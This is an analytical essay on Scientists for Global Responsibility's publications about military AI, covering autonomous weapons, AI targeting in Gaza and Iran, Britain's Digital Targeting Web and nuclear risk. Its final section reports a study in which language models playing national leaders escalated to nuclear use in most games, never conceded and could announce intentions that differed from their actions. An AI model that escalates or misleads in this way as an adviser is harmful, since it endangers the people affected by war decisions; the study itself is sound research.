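# Scientists for Global Responsibility on military artificial intelligence

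## What SGR is, what it has published on military AI, and what its members think

Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) is an independent British membership organisation of natural and social scientists, engineers, IT professionals and architects. Founded in 1992, it campaigns on the ethics of science and technology, especially on weapons and climate change. Since 2007 it has also published on military robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Its writers argue that states should ban weapons that can choose their own targets, that military AI contributes to arms races and raises the risk of accidental nuclear war, and that the universities and technology companies doing the research are partly responsible.

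SGR is small and has been shrinking. It had about 750 members in October 2017, according to SGR's *SGR welcomes award of Nobel Peace Prize 2017* (2017), and the same number a year later. *Scientists welcome key milestone for nuclear weapons ban treaty*, an SGR press release from autumn 2020, gives 700. SGR's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) gives 589 for the end of February 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives 562 a year later. The two recent figures count "members and supporters" together, so the number of members alone may have fallen further. Income in the latest year was about £81,000, more than two-thirds of it from grants.

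In *Issues*, Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) lists the four issues it works on: disarmament and security, climate change and energy, who controls science and technology, and emerging technologies. Military AI comes under both disarmament and emerging technologies. In *Security and disarmament*, SGR concludes that scientists and engineers have a special responsibility to society because weapons development depends on them. This helps to explain why several of its articles on autonomous weapons are about universities.

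Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Affiliations and collaborations* lists more than 20 networks, coalitions and campaigns to which SGR is affiliated. One is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations that wants new international law on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* lists SGR under the United Kingdom. SGR does not seem to lead the British branch. When Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) wrote to the government on behalf of the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the five signatories came from Drone Wars, the United Nations Association, Amnesty International, Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. SGR is also a partner of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and prints "Part of the campaign awarded the 2017 Nobel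 Peace Prize" on its annual reports. The phrase is accurate, but the prize honoured the work of hundreds of organisations on a nuclear treaty and is unrelated to what SGR has written about AI.

Three people appear repeatedly in that writing. Stuart Parkinson has been executive director for more than 20 years and holds a doctorate in climate change science, according to the conference programme (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2025). Andrew Simms, the assistant director, is a writer, campaigner and former policy director of the New Economics Foundation, a think tank. He was the main author of SGR's only report on AI, the briefing *Artificial intelligence* (Simms and Parkinson, 2018). Philip Inglesant, a retired academic who advises SGR's board, spent 20 years teaching and researching the social side of computing, including AI.

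### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems

An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. An AI targeting system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve, but does not carry out attacks itself.

A 2002 drone strike illustrates the difference between an AI targeting system and an autonomous weapon. Sharkey (2008) recounts in *The grim reality of robots at war* that a Predator drone steered itself over a car full of al-Qaida suspects, and pilots 7,000 miles away decided to destroy the car. If software had picked the car out of the drone's video and shown it to the pilots as a likely target, that software would have been an AI targeting system, and the pilots would still have decided whether to fire. If the drone had instead matched the car to a stored description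 and fired without waiting for approval, it would have been an autonomous weapon.

In autumn 2011, Sharkey wrote in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* that people remotely piloted every armed robot then used in war and chose its targets. Software has since begun to help choose targets. The Nation (2026) reported that Palantir developed the algorithms that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, used to identify potential targets for armed Predators. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how AI is now also used in decisions about how much force to use and how much civilian harm to expect.

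Campaigners judge both kinds of system by whether they allow "meaningful human control", which means that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The exact requirements are disputed. For example, a pilot who approves every suggestion within seconds is formally in charge, but may not have enough knowledge or time for that control to count as meaningful.

### The published record

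SGR's writing on the subject begins with *Predators, drones and robofly* (Langley, 2007). Chris Langley, then SGR's principal researcher, described military funding for robotics and sorted the machines into land vehicles, aircraft, insect-sized devices and powered suits for soldiers. *Armed drones* (Hookes, 2011) is also about remotely piloted aircraft. The most recent items include the conference slides *Polluter and cyber elites* (Parkinson, 2025) and the article *The AI surge* (Inglesant, 2026), published in the eighth issue of *Responsible Science*, the annual journal SGR started in 2019.

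The table combines Scientists for Global Responsibility's own list of outputs, *AI & robotics*, with later and related items from its *Emerging technologies* and, for the last row, its *News*. It leaves out a few pieces on AI in general.

| Date | Author | Standing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2007 | Langley | SGR | Military funding and uses of robotics |
| Winter 2008 | Sharkey | Guest | Robots that decide whom to kill |
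| Winter 2011 | Hookes | SGR | Armed drones |
| Autumn 2011 | Sharkey | Guest | Automation of warfare |
| September 2015 | Lucy Suchman | Guest | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| November 2018 | Simms and Parkinson | SGR | AI in general, with a section on weapons |
| June 2019 | Peter Burt | Guest | Autonomous armed drones |
| June 2019 | John Finney | Guest | Prospects of robotic warfare |
| October 2021 | Leyla Manthorpe Rizatepe | Guest | UK universities and autonomous weapons |
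| April 2022 | Stuart Parkinson | SGR | Military priorities in British science policy |
| September 2022 | Alba Andrés Sánchez | Guest | Military partnerships with universities |
| May 2023 | Nico Edwards | SGR director from 2025 | UK universities and autonomous weapons |
| June 2024 | Several SGR figures | SGR | Advice to a new government, partly on AI and the military |
| February 2025 | Philip Inglesant | SGR adviser | Erosion of AI safeguards |
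| October 2025 | Parkinson | SGR | Shared interests of polluting and technology companies |
| March 2026 | Inglesant | SGR adviser | The civilian AI industry |
| April 2026 | Andrew Simms | SGR | Fossil fuel and information industries |

Ten of these items are entirely about military robots, drones or autonomous weapons, and guests wrote seven of them. Much of the specialist knowledge came from these guests. Noel Sharkey was a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and Burt had written a report on British military research for the campaign group Drone Wars UK. A guest's article is better evidence of what SGR thought worth publishing than of SGR's own views. The 2018 briefing comes closest to a statement of SGR's position, although less than two of its pages are about weapons and the rest cover driverless cars, home assistants, facial recognition and jobs.

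Parkinson alone produced very little of the record. His 2022 article was about science policy. Only one slide of his 2025 talk covered militaries and the technology industry. On it he noted that the use of drones, AI and autonomous systems was growing, that companies had dropped promises to limit military work, and that arms-control talks were progressing slowly. He referred his audience to Inglesant's 2025 article for the dropped promises.

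SGR's recent research on the military has mostly covered carbon emissions and nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Parkinson reviewed 11 studies of how rising military spending will increase greenhouse gas emissions, and in November he reported that official data cover only a small fraction of armed forces' emissions. A study of the climate strategies of 26 national militaries followed in July 2026. Philip Webber, SGR's co-chair, writes regularly on nuclear arms. Funding partly explains this focus. In 2025-26 SGR received two grants of £20,000, one for work on climate change and the military and one for work on the military's role in science education, and it reported no grant for work on AI. The closest thing to current research on autonomous weapons is Nico Edwards's doctoral work. Edwards collected evidence at a London arms fair on how companies market these weapons.

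An article on military AI from Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) is overdue. Inglesant wrote in March 2026 that the growing military use of AI was an especially important ethical issue and would "be covered in a separate article". SGR's news page listed no such article on 24 November 2026. On 1 December, the newest item on AI was still one from 10 September by James Parr, the founder of Trillium Technologies, on what stands in the way of AI becoming a force for good. SGR's May 2026 publication on the Iran war was about the war's environmental impact.

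### The 2018 conference and survey

SGR launched the 2018 briefing at its annual conference in London on 3 November. About 60 people attended, according to Parkinson's *Autonomous weapons, driverless cars and friendly spies in the home* (2019). Burt said that drones were so far autonomous only in functions such as take-off and navigation, but that research was moving towards autonomy in the decision to fire. Finney, who had co-written a UN report on robot ethics, divided robots into "deterministic" ones, whose behaviour a programmer can reliably predict, and "cognitive" ones, which use machine learning and make their own decisions. According to the UN report, existing law could broadly cover deterministic robots, but cognitive ones would need new rules.

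Simms presented a survey of SGR's members and wider supporters that he and Parkinson had carried out for the briefing. Of the 82 people who answered, 85% were members. That is about 70 people, or just under a tenth of the membership.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who will gain power from AI? | Corporations 94%, citizens 1% |
| Who will gain economically? | Corporations 94%, citizens 1% |
| Does AI make you feel in control of your life? | Less 88%, more 4%, no change 8% |
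| How well can developers predict the consequences? | Poorly or not at all 83%, well or very well 8% |
| How much must go wrong before AI does significant harm? | Little or not much, about 70%; a lot, 11%; AI cannot be regulated, 19% |
| What are the chances of things going badly wrong with autonomous weapons? | High 89%, medium 8.5% |
| The same, with driverless cars | High or medium 84% |
| The same, with digital assistants | High or medium 82% |
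| Does AI need more regulation? | More 96% |
| What future will AI tend towards? | Dystopian 82%, unchanged 14%, utopian 5% |

These percentages describe only the people who replied. Members chose whether to answer, and those with strong feelings about AI had more reason to. The 89% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way if SGR had drawn 82 names at random and heard from all of them. The poll shows only that 61 members, or 8% of the 750, saw a high chance of things going badly wrong with autonomous weapons; about 680 members gave no view. The result also cannot be generalised to all scientists, because the respondents had all joined an organisation that campaigns on the ethics of technology. Simms and Parkinson called the poll "an expert sounding", but about half of SGR's members came from the natural sciences, and the two did not report how many respondents worked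 on AI or on weapons.

The survey's wording also limits what can be concluded from the answers. Respondents rated the chances of "things going badly wrong" without being given a definition of an autonomous weapon, a time period or criteria for "badly wrong". The phrase could cover anything from a malfunction on a test range to an accidental nuclear war. The survey also did not ask about a ban. Someone who saw a high chance of disaster might still oppose one, for instance because they believed hostile states would ignore it. The 96% who wanted more regulation were answering a question about AI in general. The first two questions, about corporations gaining at the expense of citizens, may also have influenced later answers.

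The comparison between technologies is more reliable, because the same people rated each one on the same scale. Nearly nine in ten rated the danger from autonomous weapons as high, compared with no more than 51% for driverless cars and 56% for digital assistants. The members and supporters engaged enough to reply were alarmed about AI in general, and especially about autonomous weapons.

The last question let respondents name the biggest issue in their own words, and Simms and Parkinson printed a selection. Loss of control, inequality and unaccountable companies come up more often in the selection than weapons. One respondent chose autonomous military systems, saying they make "war by accident - including nuclear war" more likely. Another, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, noted that it aims to ban every autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control.

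## Weapons that select their own targets, and AI that proposes targets

Most of SGR's articles on military robots are about autonomous weapons, but much of the AI that armed forces now use in war only proposes targets to people. The difference matters because several of SGR's writers treated a human decision-maker as the safeguard that autonomous weapons lacked. Sharkey wrote in 2008 that remote-controlled drones carried only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike. Suchman's *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015) put drones in a separate class from autonomous weapons, because a military lawyer checked the targets of American drones and someone could answer for each attack.

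### Telling civilians from fighters

Sharkey's articles of 2008 and 2011 together give the fullest version of the argument that a machine cannot obey the laws of war:

1. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or captured fighters. They also require attackers to weigh the risk to civilians against the military advantage.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets must make these judgements without help.
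3. No machine can make them reliably.
4. States should therefore prohibit such weapons.

Most of Sharkey's evidence supports step 3. In 2008 he imagined a robot shooting a child who pointed her ice cream at it because she wanted to share. In 2011 he wrote that sensors could just about recognise a human shape. Programmers could not just tell a robot to spare civilians, because the law doesn't define a civilian precisely enough to turn into code. Soldiers fill that gap with common sense. There is also no unit for measuring disproportionate suffering.

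The remarks about sensors are now dated, since image-recognition software can usually tell an ice cream from a gun. The rest is less dated, because a picture of a man with a rifle often does not show whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer.

Suchman argued that a legitimate target is an opponent who is fighting and poses an imminent threat, and that people themselves find this increasingly hard to judge, so nobody could specify it well enough to automate it. This version of the argument does not rely on any claim about sensors. She overstated the legal requirement, because in a war between states forces may generally attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, unless they are wounded, captured or surrendering. Her argument is much stronger for insurgents in a city than for tanks on an open battlefield. She herself made an exception for incoming missiles, which have very specific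 signatures.

Bad information can lead to civilian deaths even when people choose every target. Langley gave the example of a Predator that fired on a house in Pakistan in January 2006, killing 18 people but missing the al-Qaeda member who was the intended target. Hookes estimated that at least a third of those killed by drones in Afghanistan and Pakistan were non-combatants, although the briefing he quoted in support said only "probably civilians". He also cited Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote that the legality of a targeted killing depends heavily on the reliability of the intelligence behind it, and added that this intelligence was often faulty.

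An opponent can accept all of this and still ask whether machines would do worse than soldiers. Sharkey conceded that humans make errors and behave unethically, but replied that they can be held accountable for what they do. His argument about civilians therefore depends partly on an argument about responsibility.

### Responsibility for unlawful killings

Sharkey, Suchman and Finney all made some version of the following argument:

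1. The laws of war restrain armies only if someone answers for an unlawful killing.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, no human chose that person, and the people behind the weapon may have been unable to foresee the choice.
4. Nobody can then fairly answer for the killing, so states should not leave such choices to machines.

Sharkey wrote that blame could fall on the manufacturer, the programmer, the designer, the defence department, the commanders, the operator or the enemy, who might have tricked the robot. In *Prospects of robotic warfare are chilling but recognised*, Finney (2019) explained why step 3 might be true. A robot is an intermediary between its user and the outcome. Responsibility is clear for what he called a "deterministic" robot, but a "cognitive" robot's behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings is "in essence 'random'",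 and he thought it problematic to assign responsibility for that. The report he had co-written for UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science concluded that only an accountable human may decide to kill.

Responsibility depends on whether people can predict what a robot will do, and Finney's distinction between programmed and learning robots does not quite capture that. A neural network that stopped learning before deployment can give the same output for the same input every time, yet its engineers may still be unable to say what it will do in a new street.

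The usual objection to step 4 is that the law can hold the commander who launches the weapon responsible for it. Commanders are already responsible for artillery, although nobody knows exactly where each shell will land. But gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, while a learning system's error rate may be unknown in a place unlike its training data. The argument is therefore strong against autonomous weapons in crowded and unfamiliar places, but weak against a missile-defence system that does one well-tested job.

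### Distance and the decision to use force

Langley argued in 2007 that high-technology warfare, which supposedly reduces casualties, makes war more acceptable and so easier to start. The reasoning is short:

1. The prospect of losing soldiers restrains governments from using force.
2. Robots and remote weapons reduce those losses.
3. Governments that have them will therefore use force more often.

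The Ministry of Defence accepted the first step of this argument. Its 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, quoted by One World Column (2011), lists the risk to one's own forces among the factors "controlling and limiting aggressive policy". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control reached the same conclusion as Langley about autonomous weapons in a memorandum summarised by Leeds Beckett University (2015).

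The argument also has a psychological version, about operators rather than governments. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, wrote that the distance between weapon operators and the people they kill greatly reduces the barriers to killing. Defenders of drone crews disagree. One, in a Guardian article reproduced in Verso's *‘Attack of the drones’*, quoted a pilot who said they had never felt more connected to the ground than when flying a Reaper.

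Langley gave no figures on how often states used force before and after they acquired drones. His argument also applies to body armour and cruise missiles, which few people want to ban. Governments also have a duty to protect their soldiers. His argument is a reason for parliaments to examine remote warfare more closely, but a weak basis for prohibiting a type of weapon.

Hookes added that drones were almost tailor-made for use against poor people, because a technologically advanced state could shoot the drones down. The war in Ukraine has made that prediction out of date. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observe that far smaller militaries can now hold their own with cheap, precise systems that use AI.

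### The case for military AI, and British policy

Supporters expect these systems to strike more precisely, put fewer soldiers at risk and react faster than people can. Guy Edwards, an RAF wing commander, argued in *Air Power Review* that none of the moral, ethical or legal arguments against highly automated weapons was "truly compelling". He expected the weapons to bring many advantages at acceptable risk, and countries that went without them to be at a severe military disadvantage.

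There is little evidence that AI makes strikes more precise. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the early American use of Project Maven's AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose. The software may not have caused the rise, because President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. But anyone who claims that AI makes strikes more precise would expect the harm to have fallen.

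Speed is a better argument, at least for defence, because a ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. Suchman's exception for missiles suggests that even some supporters of a ban accept this.

British policy has changed since SGR's contributors criticised it. *Lethal and autonomous* (Burt, 2019) quoted the Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine, which counted a system as autonomous only if it understood "higher-level intent and direction". The ministry could therefore say that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that it did not intend to develop them. Burt thought this definition hid what was happening. He argued that drones gain autonomy module by module, so an autonomous weapon is likely to emerge as a new combination of existing parts, several of which the ministry was funding. Many of those parts have harmless uses, so the funding did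 not prove that the ministry intended to build such a weapon, but it did show that the ministry's promise ruled out little.

By 2024 the UK Government preferred to have no official definition of "fully" autonomous weapons. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it rejected a Lords committee's proposal to define them by their ability to attack without further human action. It argued that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which could catch systems that have the potential to act autonomously but never do so in practice. It also argued that adversaries would ignore the rules and use them to hold Britain back, and that existing humanitarian law already prohibited the behaviour that worried the committee.

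The government did commit to "meaningful human control", which it intends to exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". People can be involved before use, by testing the system and training its operators; during use, by setting its limits and monitoring it; and afterwards, by investigating what happened. How much autonomy is acceptable depends on the setting, and the government thought a high-speed air-defence system might warrant more than a weapon in a complex urban environment. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, the more detailed policy that the reply had promised.

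Campaigners also demand meaningful human control, but they mean that a person decides on each use of force. Under the British version, the human involvement could in principle come from engineers and commanders before launch, and nobody would need to approve the individual attack. The government's position is reasonable for missile defence, but for attacks on people it leaves open the question SGR's contributors were asking.

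### Approving a target and deciding on it

A person can also approve every attack without really deciding on any of them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a hearing of a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told its members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

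Much of the work of choosing a target is done before the person who approves it sees a proposal. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage, and describes uses of AI in the process. In the story, algorithms scan satellite images for anomalies and flag twelve sites in a month as potential targets. An officer who reviews those twelve cannot easily know what the software missed or mislabelled.

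The number of mistakes that get past human reviewers depends on the software's error rate, the number of proposals and the time available to review each one. In an example with invented figures, four officers each spend five hours a day reviewing proposals, a total of 1,200 minutes. They catch 80% of the software's mistakes if they have 12 minutes per proposal, and 20% if they have 72 seconds. They never reject a correct proposal.

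| Illustrative figures, per day | Low volume | High volume | High volume, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of proposals that are wrong | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Review time for each proposal | 12 minutes | 72 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 80 | 40 |
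| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2% | 8% | 4% |

Ten times as many proposals lead to 40 times as many wrong targets, because there are more mistakes and the officers catch fewer of them. Even with software that errs half as often, the higher volume leads to 20 times as many wrong targets as the original software did at the lower volume. If the force had adopted the better software and kept the volume at 100 proposals, wrong targets would have fallen from two to one. Whether AI protects civilians therefore depends heavily on whether commanders use it to choose targets more carefully or to strike more often.

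The example also assumes that the officers can check a proposal against independent information. If they rely on the same outdated record as the software, they may miss its errors however long they take.

### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The best-known allegations concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If their account is accurate, their approval was close to a formality. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that it did not use AI to identify militants. Cole and Wilkinson note that Amnesty International and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the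 reported use of Lavender, and that Israel denies this. The system's existence is undisputed, but claims about how much officers relied on it and how many deaths its mistakes caused remain allegations.

Mysyshyn told the hearing that AI has cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, the kind of case SGR's contributors had feared. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Cole and Wilkinson do not explain whether the drone mistook the three for soldiers, which would matter for Sharkey's argument.

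The most detailed evidence comes from Minab in southern Iran, where US missiles hit a primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 dead and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October.

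*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises American media reports of the investigators' findings. US intelligence had listed the school's site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

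AI's share of the blame is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, which is compatible with retired US general David Petraeus's stated belief that a human made the final decision. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, blames AI in the headline, but the article also lists old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. The outdated entry could have misled human analysts too. The software reportedly contributed because people trusted it to make a check that it did not make.

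### Which arguments apply to AI targeting systems

Hookes's argument about intelligence applies almost unchanged to Minab. The mistake there was reportedly an old database entry, which neither better image recognition nor human approval would have corrected unless someone had looked at newer information. Sharkey's examples of robots misreading a street have little bearing on this case.

The argument about responsibility applies differently to AI targeting systems. The worry with an autonomous weapon is that nobody chose the victim, whereas an officer has approved the AI system's target and can formally answer for it. This nominally meets Suchman's test for drones, but the officer may have had too little time or information to deserve most of the blame. Minab fits Sharkey's description of a long chain of possible culprits: an analyst recorded the change in the wrong place, staff expected the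 software to catch such errors, and the supplier disclaimed responsibility for the data.

Langley's argument about distance hardly applies to software that proposes targets, because such software does not by itself move soldiers out of danger. A related concern is that armed forces that can find targets faster can attack more of them, so the number of wrong targets may grow even as the software improves. Langley came closest to raising this concern in 2007, when he described automatic target recognition that helped people decide whom or what to fire at. He noted that its margins of error were wide and that the American and British armed forces did not seem to collect data on errors consistently. Without such data, nobody can fill in the table above with real figures.

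A ban limited to autonomous weapons would not cover systems like Lavender and Maven as long as a person approved each target. To cover them, SGR would have to argue for rules on review time, independent checks and error recording.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a large targeting system of its own. The Digital Targeting Web will connect "sensors" (equipment that finds targets), "deciders" (people or systems that choose between them) and "effectors" (weapons). The government announced it in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion. It committed to a first basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 study by the London defence think tank RUSI. The officials in charge want to be able to find and attack targets "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030.

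The web is meant to increase both the speed and the number of attacks, which weakened human review in the example above. It is not an autonomous weapon, and RUSI's description does not require machines to make the final choice. British officials also expect greater accuracy, and better links between databases could prevent a failure like the one reported at Minab, where the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

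Another RUSI study, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, advises armed forces to delegate more authority to gain speed while keeping legal and ethical safeguards. The November study concludes that the Digital Targeting Web has strong foundations but gaps in implementation. Its eight key recommendations cover matters such as funding, digital skills, technical standards and large-scale exercises. None deals with how much time a person should have to review a target, or how often reviewers catch mistakes.

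## Arms races, nuclear escalation and the call for a ban

Most of the 2018 briefing's section on weapons is about war between major powers and accidental nuclear launch, either of which could kill far more people than errors in choosing individual targets. Simms and Parkinson argued that AI would tempt governments with false hopes of quick victory, that autonomous weapons would spread to terrorists and dictators, and that AI would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

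### The promise of quick wins

Simms and Parkinson's argument about quick wins is historical:

1. Before 1914, military planners expected railways and quick-firing artillery to make wars short. Later, air forces expected heavy bombing to force a rapid surrender.
2. Both world wars were long, and the new weapons made them more destructive. Western overconfidence in technology also helped to prolong the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.
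3. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset Strategy", which relied on big data, autonomous systems and robotics to preserve American dominance. It promised "clean", "smart" and "precise" force.
4. Governments should expect this promise to fail too.

According to the briefing, which takes its explanation from the historian James Simms, planners predicted the effects of new weapons by studying how armies had fought earlier wars.

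The examples are selective. Railways helped Prussia defeat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and drones helped Azerbaijan beat Armenian forces in 44 days in 2020. Iraq is only a partial example of a quick victory, since American troops reached Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003 but then faced years of insurgency. New technology can win battles quickly, especially when only one side has it, but it has much less effect on what happens after the battle or once the enemy has adapted.

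Recent wars fit the briefing's warning better than the Pentagon's promise. Both sides in Ukraine use drones and AI, and the war was in its fifth year in 2026. The Iran war, in which American forces used Maven, had lasted almost nine months by 20 November, when Iran's foreign minister was still calling for diplomacy and President Trump rejected Iran's terms. Neither war ended quickly despite faster targeting, though this doesn't show whether AI lengthened them.

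Even if Simms and Parkinson are right, the history they recount is a reason to distrust forecasts of easy victory with any weapon, and gives no special reason to ban autonomous ones.

### Spread to armed groups and despots

Simms and Parkinson expected a global trade in small, cheap armed drones, with despots and armed groups among the buyers. If states deployed autonomous weapons widely, they wrote, armed groups would "inevitably" get them too. A user could combine a drone with facial recognition to assassinate someone, or program drones to hunt members of a particular group, though the drones would make many errors. Hackers could also take over a state's own drones.

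Remotely piloted drones have already spread in this way. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and the Houthis in Yemen have launched long-range attack drones at Saudi Arabia, Israel and merchant ships. Autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed.

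A ban's effect on the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups would depend on where the groups get the technology. A ban would discourage arms companies from mass-producing these weapons, which would leave fewer for groups to buy, steal or receive from friendly governments. It would do little to stop a group from adding image-recognition software to a commercial drone, because the software and the drone both have many civilian uses. Bans on chemical weapons have had a similar limit. Most states gave up their stocks, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

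Simms and Parkinson also used chemical weapons to explain why a great power might accept a ban. Citing the physicist Max Tegmark, they wrote that the United States came to see them as a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction", more useful to its enemies than to itself. (Their example of earlier American use, Agent Orange, is a poor one, because the chemical weapons treaty's definition does not generally cover herbicides.) The same reasoning could apply to cheap autonomous drones, but the United States has not accepted it so far and opposed binding rules on them in November 2026.

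### Accidental nuclear war

The briefing's nuclear argument is mainly about the information that reaches a leader:

1. The United States and Russia keep hundreds of nuclear weapons ready to fire on detection of an incoming attack, before it lands. This is called launch on warning.
2. A president would have only minutes to decide.
3. Faulty sensors, computer errors and human mistakes can all produce a false warning.
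4. Malware could corrupt the warning too, and machine learning could make the malware more sophisticated.
5. AI therefore makes it more likely that a leader will answer an attack that is not happening.

Past false alarms support the third step. In 1979 a training program made American screens show a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip did the same. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, although he could not be certain it was one.

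The briefing's evidence for the fourth step is weaker. One example is Stuxnet, malware almost certainly built by the United States and Israel, which researchers discovered in 2010. It got into an Iranian nuclear site whose computers had no internet connection, but the site enriched uranium and had nothing to do with missile warning. Stuxnet also did not use machine learning. It destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges out of several thousand, and Iran replaced them.

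Simms and Parkinson also mentioned a Bloomberg report, published a month before the briefing, that China had used tiny chips to hack American companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro, the company whose servers supposedly contained the chips, all denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Simms and Parkinson wrote that China "was reported" to have used them but left out the denials. Their third example, spyware hidden in hard drives and attributed to the US National Security Agency, has better support.

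States can therefore get malware into well-protected equipment, but the briefing contains no case of malware reaching a nuclear warning system. AI might also reduce false alarms, for instance by comparing data from several sensors and recognising a reflection.

A simple calculation shows how these effects could combine. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of serious false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that a leader fires because of one. The figures here are invented:

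| | False alarms | Chance that one leads to a launch | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | One in 10 years | 1% | 0.1% | About 5% |
| With AI, checked as carefully | One in 20 years | 1% | 0.05% | About 2.5% |
| With AI, trusted too much | One in 20 years | 3% | 0.15% | About 7% |

Software that halves the number of false alarms can still raise the overall risk if people become too ready to believe the ones that remain. Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new, and an officer whose software had been right for 15 years might believe a false alarm.

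Governments reply that people will stay in charge. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These promises make it less likely that a machine will launch missiles by itself, but a leader could still order a launch because of a false warning, which is what Simms and Parkinson feared.

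A government might also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Michael Horowitz and colleagues which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

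A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover warning software. Ending launch on warning would help much more, because leaders would then have time to check an alarm, whatever had caused it. Defenders of the practice argue that an attacker could otherwise destroy land-based missiles before they were fired. That matters less for a country with nuclear-armed submarines, which are hard to find and can retaliate later.

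### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders who keep the final decision may still ask AI for advice. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, studied how language models reason in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two fictional powers. He used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

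In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice first. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but not that it was an accident.

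At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
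| Games in which its action reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
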